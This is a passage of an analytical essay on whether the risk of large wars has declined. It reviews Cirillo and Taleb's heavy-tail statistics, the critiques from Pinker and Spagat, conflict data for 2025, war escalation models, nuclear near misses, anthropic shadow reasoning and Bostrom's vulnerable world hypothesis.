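They argue that sixty years without a conflict that killed five million people is far too short to show that the risk has fallen, because the average gap between such conflicts is 93 years. If they occurred at random at that rate, the chance of seeing none in sixty years would be 52 per cent. But the 93-year average covers many centuries in which the world had only a few hundred million people. In the third century, five million deaths meant about one person in forty. If wars kill in proportion to population, conflicts of that size should be more frequent today, and a long gap between them would be more surprising.

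The gaps over the whole two thousand years also don't seem to fit a constant rate. If the rate were constant, gaps averaging 93 years would typically differ from that average by about 68 years, but the recorded gaps differ by 114. Missing records from early centuries could explain this, so Cirillo and Taleb tested for a trend only in the period since 1500. They found that the gaps between large conflicts in that period fit a constant rate and that the length of one gap doesn't help predict the next. They concluded that over the last 500 years humanity "has shown to be as violent as usual".

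That conclusion is too strong even on their own evidence. Their list has 504 conflicts since 1500, so a constant rate would produce about 20 every 20 years, give or take four or five. But in the symposium chapter, Cirillo and Taleb say the number of conflicts per 20 years clearly increases, and suggest that historians may record recent conflicts more completely. If so, the counts reflect changes in record-keeping as well as in war, and a flat count of large wars could hide a real rise or fall. Coulson (2022), in *On (the Likelihood of) War*, also found no decline using a different catalogue of conflicts, but reports that wars do not break out at random.

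### Old death tolls, merged wars and rescaling

The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China shows how uncertain old death tolls are. Cirillo and Taleb list estimates of 8, 13 and 36 million dead, or between 3 and 15 per cent of the world's population at the time. The estimates rest on a fall in the Chinese census count, but part of that fall could reflect a loss of officials to count people and collect taxes. Pinker used the highest estimate, which makes the present look more peaceful compared with the distant past.

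Errors like this matter much less for the exponent. Cirillo and Taleb redrew each death toll at random between the lowest and highest estimates, and ξ hardly changed. They also deleted up to a tenth of the large conflicts at random, 100,000 times, and ξ stayed above 1 in more than 99 per cent of cases. These tests are lenient because the real errors may not be random. Historians may have exaggerated ancient tolls in general, and small ancient wars are much more likely to be missing than large ones. But the heavy tail does not depend on the oldest, least reliable records. When Cirillo and Taleb used only the conflicts since 1500, ξ was still 1.41 for recorded deaths and 1.47 for rescaled ones.

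Outsiders have not been able to check this fully. The economist Michael Spagat, whose work on the decline of war appeared above, complained in a 2017 talk that Cirillo and Taleb refused to share their data. In *Statistics of War Casualties*, Mokhov (2019), a student whom Cirillo supervised, collected a new list for the years 768 to 2019 and again found a long right tail.

Merged conflicts are a more serious problem when studying the largest events. Historians often group many separate campaigns under one name, especially for the distant past. Pinker counted more than 125 years of Mongol invasions as one event, while historians have divided them into anywhere from 12 to 55 conflicts. Cirillo and Taleb say in the symposium chapter that they split long conflicts into pieces of at most 25 years, though in their paper they call any such limit arbitrary.

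This problem affects the largest relative death toll in their data, which depends heavily on how a historian chose to group the fighting. The Three Kingdoms period in China, which their table dates from 220 to 280 and their text from 184, killed 19 per cent of humanity. If its 38 million deaths were spread evenly over three conflicts of about 20 years, each would have killed about 6 per cent of the world's people.

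Rescaling has an even larger effect on individual conflicts. Boudicca's revolt killed about 75,000 people, which rescales to 2.8 million. Spagat, in *Ask a statistician what are the chances of World War III*, estimates that perhaps ten earlier wars killed a larger share of humanity than the Second World War did. Clauset's objection to dividing by population applies strongly here, because a revolt in Roman Britain would not have killed 2.8 million people, however many lived elsewhere. Using raw death tolls has the opposite fault, because it treats ancient wars as if they could have killed 7.2 billion people when only about 200 million were alive. The best available answer to this problem is that Cirillo and Taleb find a heavy tail and a shadow mean above the recorded mean with both measures.

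### Pinker's reply and Taleb's answer

The dispute with Pinker began before the study of the 565 conflicts. In 2012 Taleb posted an essay calling the long peace a statistical illusion. Pinker replied in *Fooled by Belligerence* that Taleb had misread *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, the 2011 book in which Pinker set out his thesis. He wrote that the decline of war between great powers is "a fact about the past, not a prognostication of the future", and he repeatedly denies in the book that great violence has become impossible. The book also covers slavery, torture, murder and other cruelties. These don't follow the statistics of war, and nobody expects human sacrifice, for example, to increase suddenly and enormously.

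Pinker rejected the idea that the long peace was luck. He argued that wars between great powers had essentially stopped, that conquest of territory had nearly vanished, and that developed states had cut conscription and military spending and no longer planned wars against each other. This is the right kind of evidence because it concerns the causes of war and can be assessed without waiting another century. The claim about conquest looks weaker since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a large war of conquest, but great powers have still not fought each other directly.

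His most useful point is that war can be less likely than it was even though the worst imaginable war would do more damage. He thinks it is meaningless to ask whether the world is safer overall, because no single number can combine the likelihood of war with the damage it could do. He also warns that planning for every imaginable catastrophe causes harm of its own, and gives the Iraq War as an example.

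Cirillo and Taleb think it incoherent to say that violence has fallen but that the risk of extreme events may not have. For heavy-tailed events, they write, "the mean is almost entirely determined by extremes", so anyone unsure about the extremes is also unsure about the mean. That is a fair objection to a claim about expected deaths, but Pinker's claim was about actual deaths and the frequency of wars. The objection also doesn't address his strongest evidence, which concerns the great powers. They are the states most able to fight an enormous war, so if they really have become less willing to fight each other, the chance of the largest wars has fallen too.

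In *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*, Taleb tested whether the drop in war deaths since 1945 was statistically unusual. He fitted a straight line to the rescaled death tolls of the Second World War and the roughly 205 conflicts after it, in order. The line fell by 156,000 deaths per conflict. He then simulated 100,000 histories that began with a war of the same size and continued with random draws from an unchanging distribution. The slopes of lines fitted to these histories had a standard deviation of 404,000, and the real slope was about a third of a standard deviation from their average. He concluded that a drop like this is natural after any spike.

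But this test could not have detected even an end to all deaths in conflict. If 205 conflicts in which nobody died had followed the Second World War, the fitted line would have fallen by only about 32,000 deaths per conflict, because one high point at the start of a long flat series barely changes the slope. By Taleb's standard, that decline would also be noise. His result shows that the slope isn't evidence of a decline, but it doesn't suggest that there was no decline.

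### Spagat's verdict

Spagat admires the data set but thinks it weakens Pinker's argument much less than Cirillo and Taleb believe. In Sense About Science USA's *Is the Risk of War Declining?* (2015), he credits them with the insight that if future wars are random draws from the past, another war with ten million dead is quite possible within a lifetime. But he objects to that assumption, because one unchanging process would have to account for Roman infantry formations, Mongol horsemen, trench warfare and nuclear weapons.

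Spagat's criticism holds because Cirillo and Taleb fit one curve to the large conflicts of all two thousand years and forecast as if the next war were a draw from that curve, although they write that they do not assume a single process behind all wars.

Spagat also asks what evidence could change their minds. Suppose that in 1945 the average gap between wars with ten million dead rose from 100 years to 500. Seventy quiet years would favour the new rate over the old by a factor of only about 1.75, and it would take about 375 quiet years to reach a factor of 20. Someone who looks only at the dates and sizes of wars will therefore keep believing in the old rate for centuries after it has changed. Spagat thinks that people should also consider trade, democracy and international organisations. He gives the example of a losing sports team that wins four games in a row. The streak might be luck,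 but if the team has just hired a new coach and better players, it would be foolish to ignore them.

Spagat's main objection in *Pinker versus Taleb* (2017) is to Cirillo and Taleb's logic. They fitted a model without a trend, found that the data did not contradict it, and concluded that there was no trend. Spagat illustrates the mistake with a coin that is fair for 500 tosses and gives 250 heads, then becomes biased and gives 35 heads in the next 50. A test of all 550 tosses does not detect the bias, because 285 heads is well within the range expected by chance, but a test of the last 50 alone does, because a fair coin would give a result that lopsided less than one time in a hundred.

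Researchers therefore have to compare the years before and after 1945 to find out whether anything changed, as Clauset and the change-point studies did. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel later did the same in *After the Hemoclysm*, using a broader list of 252 conventional wars, and found that such wars started dramatically less often after 1950. Spagat judges that the dates and sizes of wars support a decline and no decline almost equally, but that the wider evidence favours a decline.

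### The largest war so far and the largest possible war

None of these criticisms supports the assumption that the worst war so far is about as bad as a war can be. Spagat and Pinker dispute how likely an enormous war is, but both accept that one could happen.

From the curve fitted to recorded deaths, Cirillo and Taleb estimate that one conflict in a hundred kills at least 26.8 million people and one in a thousand kills at least 801 million, more than any conflict on record. Conflicts on their list have started about once a year since 1500, so the chance of a conflict with at least 800 million dead would be roughly 9 per cent per century. On the same curve, the chance of a conflict at least as deadly as the Second World War is about 39 per cent per century. This is close to Clauset's 43 per cent, which is based on different data and a different measure of deaths.

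A war that breaks the record will probably break it by a wide margin. On this curve, a war that kills more than 73 million people has an even chance of killing more than 200 million, and about one chance in five of killing more than 730 million. Most of the expected harm comes from conflicts deadlier than any seen so far. With the published parameters for rescaled deaths, only about one large conflict in 200 would kill a greater share of humanity than the 19 per cent killed in the Three Kingdoms period, but those conflicts account for more than 60 per cent of the shadow mean.

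These numbers depend on the curve continuing smoothly from the wars on record to the death of nearly everyone, and there is no data to confirm that it does. Wars may stop growing because armies run out of soldiers, money or reasons to fight. But the curve could also be too optimistic, because the wars it is based on were fought mostly with weapons of limited reach. As Cirillo and Taleb note, a war in ancient Italy could affect Gaul but not Australia, whereas a modern war could spread everywhere.

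The largest death toll on record mostly reflects the limits of older weapons, so it is a limited guide to how many people a new weapon could kill. The same is true of the deadliest attacks by individuals. To estimate a new weapon's potential toll, researchers have to study how far its effects spread, how quickly people can respond, and what would make the killing stop. For an engineered virus, they need to know its transmissibility, its fatality rate and how long it would take to produce a vaccine, none of which can be found in a list of past wars.

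## Armed conflict since 1946 and how wars escalate

Clauset's list of wars ends in 2003 and Cirillo and Taleb's in about 2015, so neither covers the fighting of the 2020s. The standard yearly record comes from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research group whose counts of conflicts go back to 1946. UCDP counts a state-based conflict when fighting between a government and rebels, or between governments, kills at least 25 people in a year, so many of its conflicts are far too small for the Correlates of War list.

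Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports 65 state-based conflicts in 2025, the most in any year since 1946. Thirteen of them were wars, which Uppsala defines as conflicts that kill at least 1,000 people in a year. That was the most wars since 1992. Eight of the 65 conflicts were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023 and four in 2024.

The eight conflicts were not independent. NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* (2026) lists Russia and Ukraine, India and Pakistan, Afghanistan and Pakistan, Thailand and Cambodia, Israel's separate conflicts with Iran, Syria and Yemen, and the American and British campaign against Yemen's Houthis. Israel took part in three of them, and several grew out of the same regional crisis. The count also depends on definitions. In *Global trends in armed conflict*, the Stockholm research institute SIPRI counts six conflicts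 between states in 2025, up from three. By its count, the number of countries with any armed conflict fell from 50 to 49.

### Who died in 2025

Uppsala divides deaths in organised violence into three categories.

| Category | Who does the killing | Deaths in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State-based conflict | A government and rebels, or two governments | about 153,000 |
| Non-state conflict | Organised groups fighting each other, such as drug cartels | about 14,500 |
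| One-sided violence | A government or organised group attacking civilians | about 76,500 |

One-sided violence had killed only 14,200 people in 2024. Most of the increase came from Sudan, where the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary army, killed tens of thousands of civilians after capturing the city of El Fasher in October 2025. The increase accounts for all of the rise in total deaths, from about 187,000 in 2024 to 244,600 in 2025, since all other deaths fell slightly, from about 173,000 to 168,000.

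Governments carried out just under 5,900 of the one-sided killings, according to *Conflict Trends* (Rustad 2026), a yearly report from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). Non-state groups therefore carried out more than nine-tenths of the total. But the deadliest of these groups was an army that could capture a city, so its record is weak evidence of what a few individuals could do.

The abstract of PRIO's *Conflict trends* gives a higher total for 2025, more than 255,000 deaths. This is probably a mistake, because PRIO uses Uppsala's data and the same three categories, which add up to about 244,000, and both a PRIO news release and the report's own summary give 245,000. ACLED, which collects its own data, counted at least 240,000 deaths, according to The Washington Post's *2025 was a year of heightened conflict* (2026).

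PRIO also calls the whole total "battle-related", although nearly a third of the dead were civilians killed in one-sided attacks. The long historical series cover only state-based conflict, so the 2025 figure to compare with earlier decades is 153,000 deaths.

### Earlier peaks and recent swings

By that measure, 2025 was far from the worst year since 1945. Our World in Data, a website that compiles long-run statistics, puts the toll at around half a million in some early post-war years.

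The difference is larger relative to population. According to Human Progress' *battle death rate is declining*, the rate peaked at 23 deaths per 100,000 people during the Korean War. It fell to about 2 in the late 1950s, rose to about 10 in the late 1960s as the Vietnam War intensified, and by 2016 was about 95 per cent below its peak. With some 8.2 billion people alive in 2025, 153,000 deaths come to about 1.9 per 100,000, which is close to the rate in the late 1950s even though the number of conflicts was a record.

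These comparisons have limits. Our World in Data's *Deaths in state-based conflicts by region* (2026) uses PRIO's figures before 1989 and Uppsala's afterwards. The two groups code deaths somewhat differently, though surely not enough to create a twelvefold drop. More seriously, battle deaths leave out massacres and deaths from hunger and disease caused by war. In *Monitoring Trends in Global Combat*, Lacina and Gleditsch (2005) found that battle deaths fell over most of the period from 1946 to 2002, but warned that the full toll of wars is much harder to count.

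Uppsala's totals for all organised violence have swung widely in recent years.

| Year | Deaths in organised violence |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 75,600 |
| 2022 | 310,000 |
| 2023 | 154,000 |
| 2024 | 187,000 |
| 2025 | 244,600 |

The number of people killed in organized violence can change sharply within a few years. *Organized violence, 1989–2019* (Pettersson and Öberg, 2020) reported that the toll in 2019 was the lowest since 2011. By 2022 it had quadrupled, and in 2023 it halved, according to *Organized Violence 1989–2023, and the Prevalence of Organized Crime Groups* (Davies, Engström and colleagues). Revisions add to the uncertainty. Davies, Pettersson and Sollenberg first put the toll for 2024 at almost 160,000, and Uppsala has since raised it by about 27,000, which is nearly half as large as the rise from 2024 to 2025.

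The totals vary so much because a few wars account for most of the deaths. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, about 62 per cent of all deaths in state-based conflict. All the other state-based conflicts together killed about 58,000. From 1946 to 2002, five wars caused more than half of all battle deaths.

A few bad years can refute some claims, such as that massacres on the scale of El Fasher ended with the twentieth century. But bad years, like quiet decades, are weak evidence of a change in the long-run risk of large wars. The war in Ukraine easily passes Clauset's threshold for a large war, and it appears to be the only interstate war begun between 2004 and 2025 that does. At one large war every 12.8 years, the low rate he found for the decades after 1940, we would expect one or two in that time.

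Multi-year totals are more informative than annual ones. Rustad notes that state-based conflicts killed more people in the past five years than in the previous twenty. That increase is too large to be ordinary year-to-year noise, but it could still be a chance cluster of unusually large wars, including those in Ethiopia, Ukraine and Gaza.

The number of conflicts is better evidence of a real change than the number of deaths, because one enormous war adds only one to the count. There were 65 conflicts in 2025, six more than in any earlier year. Some of the increase comes from countries with several conflicts at once. The 65 took place in only 35 countries, and Myanmar had five. Even so, the evidence that people are starting or continuing more armed conflicts is stronger than the evidence that conflicts have become deadlier.

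The Uppsala researchers suggest that the United States has turned against the international order it built. One of them, Therese Pettersson, told NPR their data cannot show that specific changes in American policy caused the increase.

### How a small war becomes a large one

If a few wars cause most of the deaths, it matters how those wars became so large. They might have begun with intense fighting, lasted unusually long, or intensified along the way. Clauset and three political scientists, Barbara Walter, Lars-Erik Cederman and Kristian Gleditsch, tried to separate these explanations in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, using PRIO's estimates of the deaths in each year of each conflict from 1946 to 2008. They describe the change from one year to the next as

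x(t+1) = λ x(t)

where x(t) is the number of battle deaths in year t and λ is the escalation factor. If λ is 3, deaths triple, and if it is one third, they fall by two-thirds.

They calculated 1,415 of these factors from 188 civil wars. In 44 per cent of cases λ was exactly 1, meaning no change, probably because the data set has only a multi-year total for many wars, which its compilers spread evenly across the years. The remaining factors follow a power law for both increases and decreases, with an exponent of about 2.1. In any year, a war has about a 10 per cent chance of roughly doubling in intensity and a 1 per cent chance of growing tenfold or more.

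Overall, a war's annual deaths are about as likely to fall tenfold as to rise tenfold, but the rise changes the number of deaths more. A war with 1,000 deaths a year kills 9,000 more people the next year if it grows tenfold, and 900 fewer if it shrinks tenfold. The average toll can therefore rise even when the typical war is no more likely to escalate than to subside.

Suppose that a war kills 200 people in its first year and then grows tenfold twice:

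first year: 200 deaths

second year: 10 × 200 = 2,000 deaths

third year: 10 × 2,000 = 20,000 deaths

total: 22,200 deaths

The yearly toll has grown a hundredfold in two years, and 90 per cent of the deaths happened in the third year. If each tenfold jump has a 1 per cent chance and the jumps are independent, the chance of two in a row is one in 10,000. But the war could also grow a hundredfold in other ways, such as a fivefold rise followed by a twentyfold one, or a year without change followed by a hundredfold jump. Under the fitted power law, a tenfold jump has about a 2 per cent chance, and the chance of growing at least a hundredfold in two years, by any route, is about one in 200. Such growth is rare for a single war, but likely to happen at least once among several hundred.

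The researchers then tested whether they needed escalation to explain the sizes of civil wars. They simulated wars without it by drawing a first-year death toll and a duration at random from real wars and multiplying the two. This produced too few wars with 1,000 to 100,000 deaths. When they instead drew a new escalation factor for each year, the simulated wars matched the real ones at all sizes.

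This is good evidence that escalation shapes most civil wars, but weaker evidence about the very largest, because the simulation without escalation also produced about the right number of those. The researchers call that agreement misleading because that simulation leaves out a tendency of very large civil wars to de-escalate.

### Civil wars slow down, but wars between states may not

By the Correlates of War count, the average interstate war since 1946 has killed about 93,000 people in battle. The average civil war has lasted longer but killed only about 21,000. Researchers attribute much of this difference to how wars develop once they are large. Civil wars with more than about 500 deaths in a year tend to be less deadly the following year, and the tendency strengthens as the toll grows. Interstate wars show no such tendency, so a large one seems as likely to grow further as to shrink.

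The difference may be because a civil war draws on the population of one country, and rebels usually have limited money and few recruits. Governments can raise taxes, conscript soldiers and bring in allies, as they did in 1914. Foreign support may remove these limits on a civil war. The Greek civil war of 1946 to 1949, in which outside powers were heavily involved, killed 154,000 people in battle in a country of 7.4 million.

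The evidence for this contrast is weak, however. The interstate data consist of 97 yearly changes from 18 wars, none of them close in size to a world war, and a mild tendency to de-escalate could easily go undetected in so small a sample. The researchers found no significant difference when they compared all the escalation factors from the two kinds of war, leaving out the years of no change. Some of the slowdown in civil wars may also be regression to the mean, because an exceptionally bloody year is usually followed by a less bloody one.

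The simulations of interstate wars required more assumptions. The researchers took first-year tolls from civil wars, multiplied them by 20, and assumed that large wars do not calm down. This version produced slightly too few of the very largest wars. A version with faster escalation closely matched the sizes of the 95 interstate wars since 1823, as did two other variants. If large wars do not calm down, escalation is therefore enough to produce the power law that Richardson found, but other mechanisms could also produce it. The 2025 preprint said that escalation can "explain" Richardson's law, while the abstract of *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, the version published in Science Advances in 2026, more cautiously calls it "a plausible mechanism".

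### What the first year reveals about the final toll

In this model, a war's total toll is its first-year toll multiplied by a sum of escalation factors:

total = x(1) × (1 + λ₁ + λ₁λ₂ + …)

Total deaths are the first year's deaths multiplied by the part in brackets, which can vary enormously. In the example above it is 111, so an outbreak with 200 deaths in its first year ended with 22,200 dead. If deaths had halved each year instead, it would have been 1.75, and the total would have been 350.

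The researchers used the model to forecast hypothetical civil wars beginning in 2025. The most likely toll was around 10,000 battle deaths in the United States or Nigeria and 50,000 in China or India, but most simulated tolls fell between 1,000 and a million. The range is wide partly because the intensity of the first year is unknown. But forecasts for three real wars under way in 2008, in Turkey, Ethiopia and Myanmar, also varied widely, even though the researchers knew how intense the fighting already was.

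A war's duration is not a reliable guide to how many people it will kill either. One Ethiopian insurgency had lasted 25 years by 2008 and killed about 650 people, while the last four years of the Chinese civil war killed more than a million. In *Explaining the Severity of Civil War*, Lacina (2006) found that the factors that predict a civil war's severity appear to be quite different from those that predict its outbreak. So even if we could forecast exactly how many wars will begin, we would still know little about how many people they will kill.

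A war can escalate only if people keep fighting it. Governments and rebels have to find more soldiers, weapons and money, and they can stop or negotiate at any point. An attack with a gun or a bomb usually stops growing once the attacker is caught or killed, but a contagious virus can keep spreading without further decisions by the attacker, who could not call it off. Each round of infections is a multiple of the last, much like x(t+1) = λ x(t), so a small first outbreak would be a poor guide to the final toll.

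## Nuclear weapons since 1945: great power held by a few

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, less than a month after its first nuclear test. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Governments held back even during the Korean and Vietnam wars, the Cuban missile crisis and several clashes between India and Pakistan. This is probably the best evidence that people can live with enormous destructive power.

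Nuclear arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, according to Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). SIPRI (2026) estimates that nine states still had 12,187 in January 2026: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. It estimates that about 2,100 to 2,200 of these were on ballistic missiles on high alert. The total is still falling, but *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts the stockpiles available for use about 130 warheads higher than a year earlier. SIPRI's researchers also see more governments relying on nuclear weapons for their defence, and one of them gave DW the examples of Finland and Sweden, which used to campaign for disarmament.

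### What 81 quiet years can show

By the rule of three, 81 years without nuclear use are compatible with an annual chance of use of up to 3/81, or about 3.7 per cent. The table shows how well different annual chances fit the record and what each would mean for the next decade if it stayed constant.

| Annual chance of nuclear use | Chance of 81 years without any | Chance of at least one use in the next ten years |
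|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 1% |
| 1% | 44% | 10% |
| 2% | 19% | 18% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 31% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 65% |

The years since 1945 without a nuclear attack all but rule out an annual chance of one in ten. But such a run is only about five times as likely with an annual chance of one in a thousand as with one in fifty, even though the second risk is twenty times the first. The calculation also leans slightly towards a low estimate, because it starts just after the only two attacks. Counting August 1945 as one event raises the upper bound on the annual chance to about 5.9 per cent.

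To narrow the range, we need to know why nobody has used the weapons.

### Deterrence, taboo or luck

The usual explanation is deterrence. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams et al., 2014) describes the common view in nuclear-armed countries that fear of massive retaliation, together with a shared understanding of how to behave, kept everyone from using the weapons. Many strategists think deterrence became reliable in the mid-1960s, when both superpowers had enough missiles on submarines and elsewhere to strike back after a surprise attack. Consistent with this theory, Japan, the only country ever to suffer a nuclear attack, could not retaliate in kind.

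The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, without using nuclear weapons against opponents who had none. Deterrence doesn't easily explain this restraint, but a moral taboo might. On this account, leaders came to regard nuclear weapons as different in kind from other weapons, and expected that anyone who used them would become an outcast. The restraint could also have more mundane explanations, since a nuclear bomb is a poor weapon against guerrillas and the opponents had nuclear-armed backers.

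Others think the world was mostly lucky, and point to the near misses. Bennett's chapter on using case studies to assess nuclear risk lists twelve cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons, seriously contemplated using them or may have considered it. It also lists thirteen close calls with an accidental or unauthorised detonation.

One of the best-known near misses occurred during the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped small practice charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow. An officer on board later recalled that the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, until Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, talked him out of it. Lewis and Aghlani (2016), in *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons*, write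 that all four Soviet submarines on the mission had authority to launch without orders from Moscow. The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) that Arkhipov may have single-handedly stopped a Soviet nuclear attack. Historians still disagree about how close the captain came to firing.

The other case is a false alarm on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches.

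Believers in deterrence can find support in both stories. Kennedy and Khrushchev were so afraid of nuclear war that they were already looking for a way out of the crisis. Petrov doubted the alarm partly because he reasoned, from the logic of deterrence, that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. But deterrence can't restrain a captain who believes the war has already started. Deterrence also made the false alarm dangerous, because a country that relies on prompt retaliation has only minutes to decide whether a warning is real. The taboo may have made both men more reluctant, although ordinary fear and good judgement would explain their actions equally well.

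How much luck was involved depends on how many other safeguards remained. Had Petrov reported an attack, his superiors could still have checked the ground radars, and the Soviet leadership would have had to order a launch. On the submarine, Arkhipov may have been the only person left to object, so the 1962 case is more alarming if the officer's account is accurate.

Near misses leave as much room for disagreement about the risk as the quiet years do. If each of Bennett's thirteen close calls had a 5 per cent chance of ending in a detonation, the chance of all thirteen ending safely would be about one in two. At 20 per cent each, it would still be about one in twenty. Bostrom cites one scholarly estimate, based on near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. An even chance of war over the 42 years from the first Soviet test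 to the Soviet collapse works out to about 1.6 per cent a year, a rate easily consistent with the quiet years. Other prominent scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, hold that the risk was always very low, which the record alone can't rule out.

### Histories with nobody left to study them

The nuclear record may also suffer from the survivorship bias that Cirillo and Taleb described, since people can look back only on histories that left someone alive. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, gave it a simple formula. Let P be the chance that some catastrophe happened during a past period, and Q the chance that humanity survives such a catastrophe. Among the possible histories that still contain people, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

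PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50 per cent and Q is 10 per cent, the formula gives 9 per cent, so people who judged the risk by their own past would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. When Q is zero, nobody ever finds such a catastrophe in their past, however likely it was. Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that historical frequencies deserve no confidence for events certain to cause extinction. They were mainly concerned with natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

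Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that survivors see too few catastrophes but argues that long survival is also evidence that the danger is low, because humanity would probably have died out if it were high. In Thomas's analysis the two effects cancel out, and over a long enough history the observed rate of catastrophes is a fair guide to the true rate. An observer on Mars, whose existence never depended on events on Earth, could take Earth's long history without fatal eruptions as evidence that such eruptions are rare. Thomas argues that someone on Earth should draw the same conclusion from the same facts.

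His examples also show when survival is poor evidence. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack learns nothing about whether their diet protects the heart. If the researcher had picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, their diet would be worth investigating. Philosophers still disagree about which researcher humanity resembles, and so about whether our own existence counts as evidence. Thomas has the stronger argument here, because the alternative requires people to ignore something they know.

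For most kinds of nuclear use, the dispute hardly matters. If an American general had used a single bomb in Korea, billions of people would still be alive today and would know about it. Q is then practically 1, so the formula returns P unchanged. Even if a war killed half of humanity, and Q is taken as one person's chance of surviving, a P of 50 per cent would look like 33 per cent. This error, a factor of 1.5, is much smaller than the uncertainty from having only 81 years of data. The essay *Nuclear fine tuning* argues that the record is misleading about nuclear catastrophe, and that the many close calls make the threat more credible. The close calls do raise the estimate, but they would do so even without a selection effect.

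Survival is much weaker evidence about technologies that nobody has discovered yet. An easy way to devastate the planet could exist without ever having occurred by accident. Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that natural processes arrange matter at random and have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements, even over billions of years. A scientist who understands the underlying physics or chemistry can go straight to the dangerous ones.

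### Why so few have the bomb

Nuclear weapons have stayed rare partly because their material is expensive and hard to produce in secret. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes large industrial facilities that are hard to hide. The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, cost more than $20 billion in today's money. By contrast, Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost around $50,000 if bought as electricity. Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, believed that a crude weapon would be alarmingly simple to build for someone who already had the plutonium.

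This bottleneck gave governments something to guard, count and inspect. Partly thanks to treaties, only nine states have the bomb more than eighty years after 1945, and as far as anyone knows no private group has ever had one. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to get nuclear weapons and failed. Bennett examined three ways such a group might come to use one and found no known close call on any of them.

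There is little evidence of nuclear restraint by private groups, because none has had a bomb. Bostrom judges that at least two of the groups that wanted one would probably have used it.

### Easy nukes and the vulnerable world

Bostrom asks what would have happened if the physics had been less kind. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead discovered a way to set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. (This is impossible in reality.)

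In the story, Szilard tries to keep the discovery secret. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he has to tell them why, which spreads the idea further. The American government could ban nuclear research, but students would wonder why, and some would work it out. Foreign scientists would find it independently. Governments could try to confiscate glass, batteries and metal, but these are everywhere. Many cities would soon be destroyed by extortionists, nihilists, people seeking revenge and a few who just wanted to see what would happen. In Bostrom's optimistic version, constant surveillance and savage punishments eventually contain the danger. In the pessimistic one, society collapses until nobody can build a bomb.

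Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white, meaning beneficial, and some are grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, so continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

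The default condition has three features. Police can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. No global authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people have a wide range of motives, including a small "apocalyptic residual" who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. Bostrom finds it plausible, though he offers no data, that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide.

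The number of successful attacks needed to devastate civilisation depends on the weapon. If a team of five needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release, one successful team would be enough. A moderately destructive technology can therefore be catastrophic if it is extremely easy to use, while an extremely destructive one need only be moderately easy to use.

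Bostrom distinguishes both cases from the danger of the Cold War, which came from a few powerful states with strong incentives to strike first. A few leaders changing their minds can make a small number of states safer, but he argues that changing people's minds helps much less when access is widespread. Halving the apocalyptic residual, the people willing to cause devastation, would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether a new weapon would take one such person or thousands. Suppose that the number required is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range, from one to ten, from ten to a hundred and so on. Halving the number of willing people lowers it by 0.3 of a tenfold range. If the uncertainty covers three such ranges, this prevents a tenth of the disasters, and if it covers six, a twentieth.

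### Surveillance, world government and their critics

Bostrom concludes from this argument that a general defence against black balls would need extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. He illustrates this with a device with cameras and microphones that everyone must wear round the neck, while software looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts human officers. He estimates that if the device cost $140 per person a year, monitoring all of humanity would take less than 1 per cent of world output. He does not recommend building it, and writes that he has given only one reason in favour, which has to be weighed against others.

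In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubted the common claim that guns, germs and computers let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, and said he had seen no data series that shows it. He quoted Anders Sandberg, one of the three people who proposed the anthropic shadow. Sandberg compared weapons by a measure of lethality and found that an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear bomb score about the same per dollar. The heavier weapons also need large support teams, and Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do.

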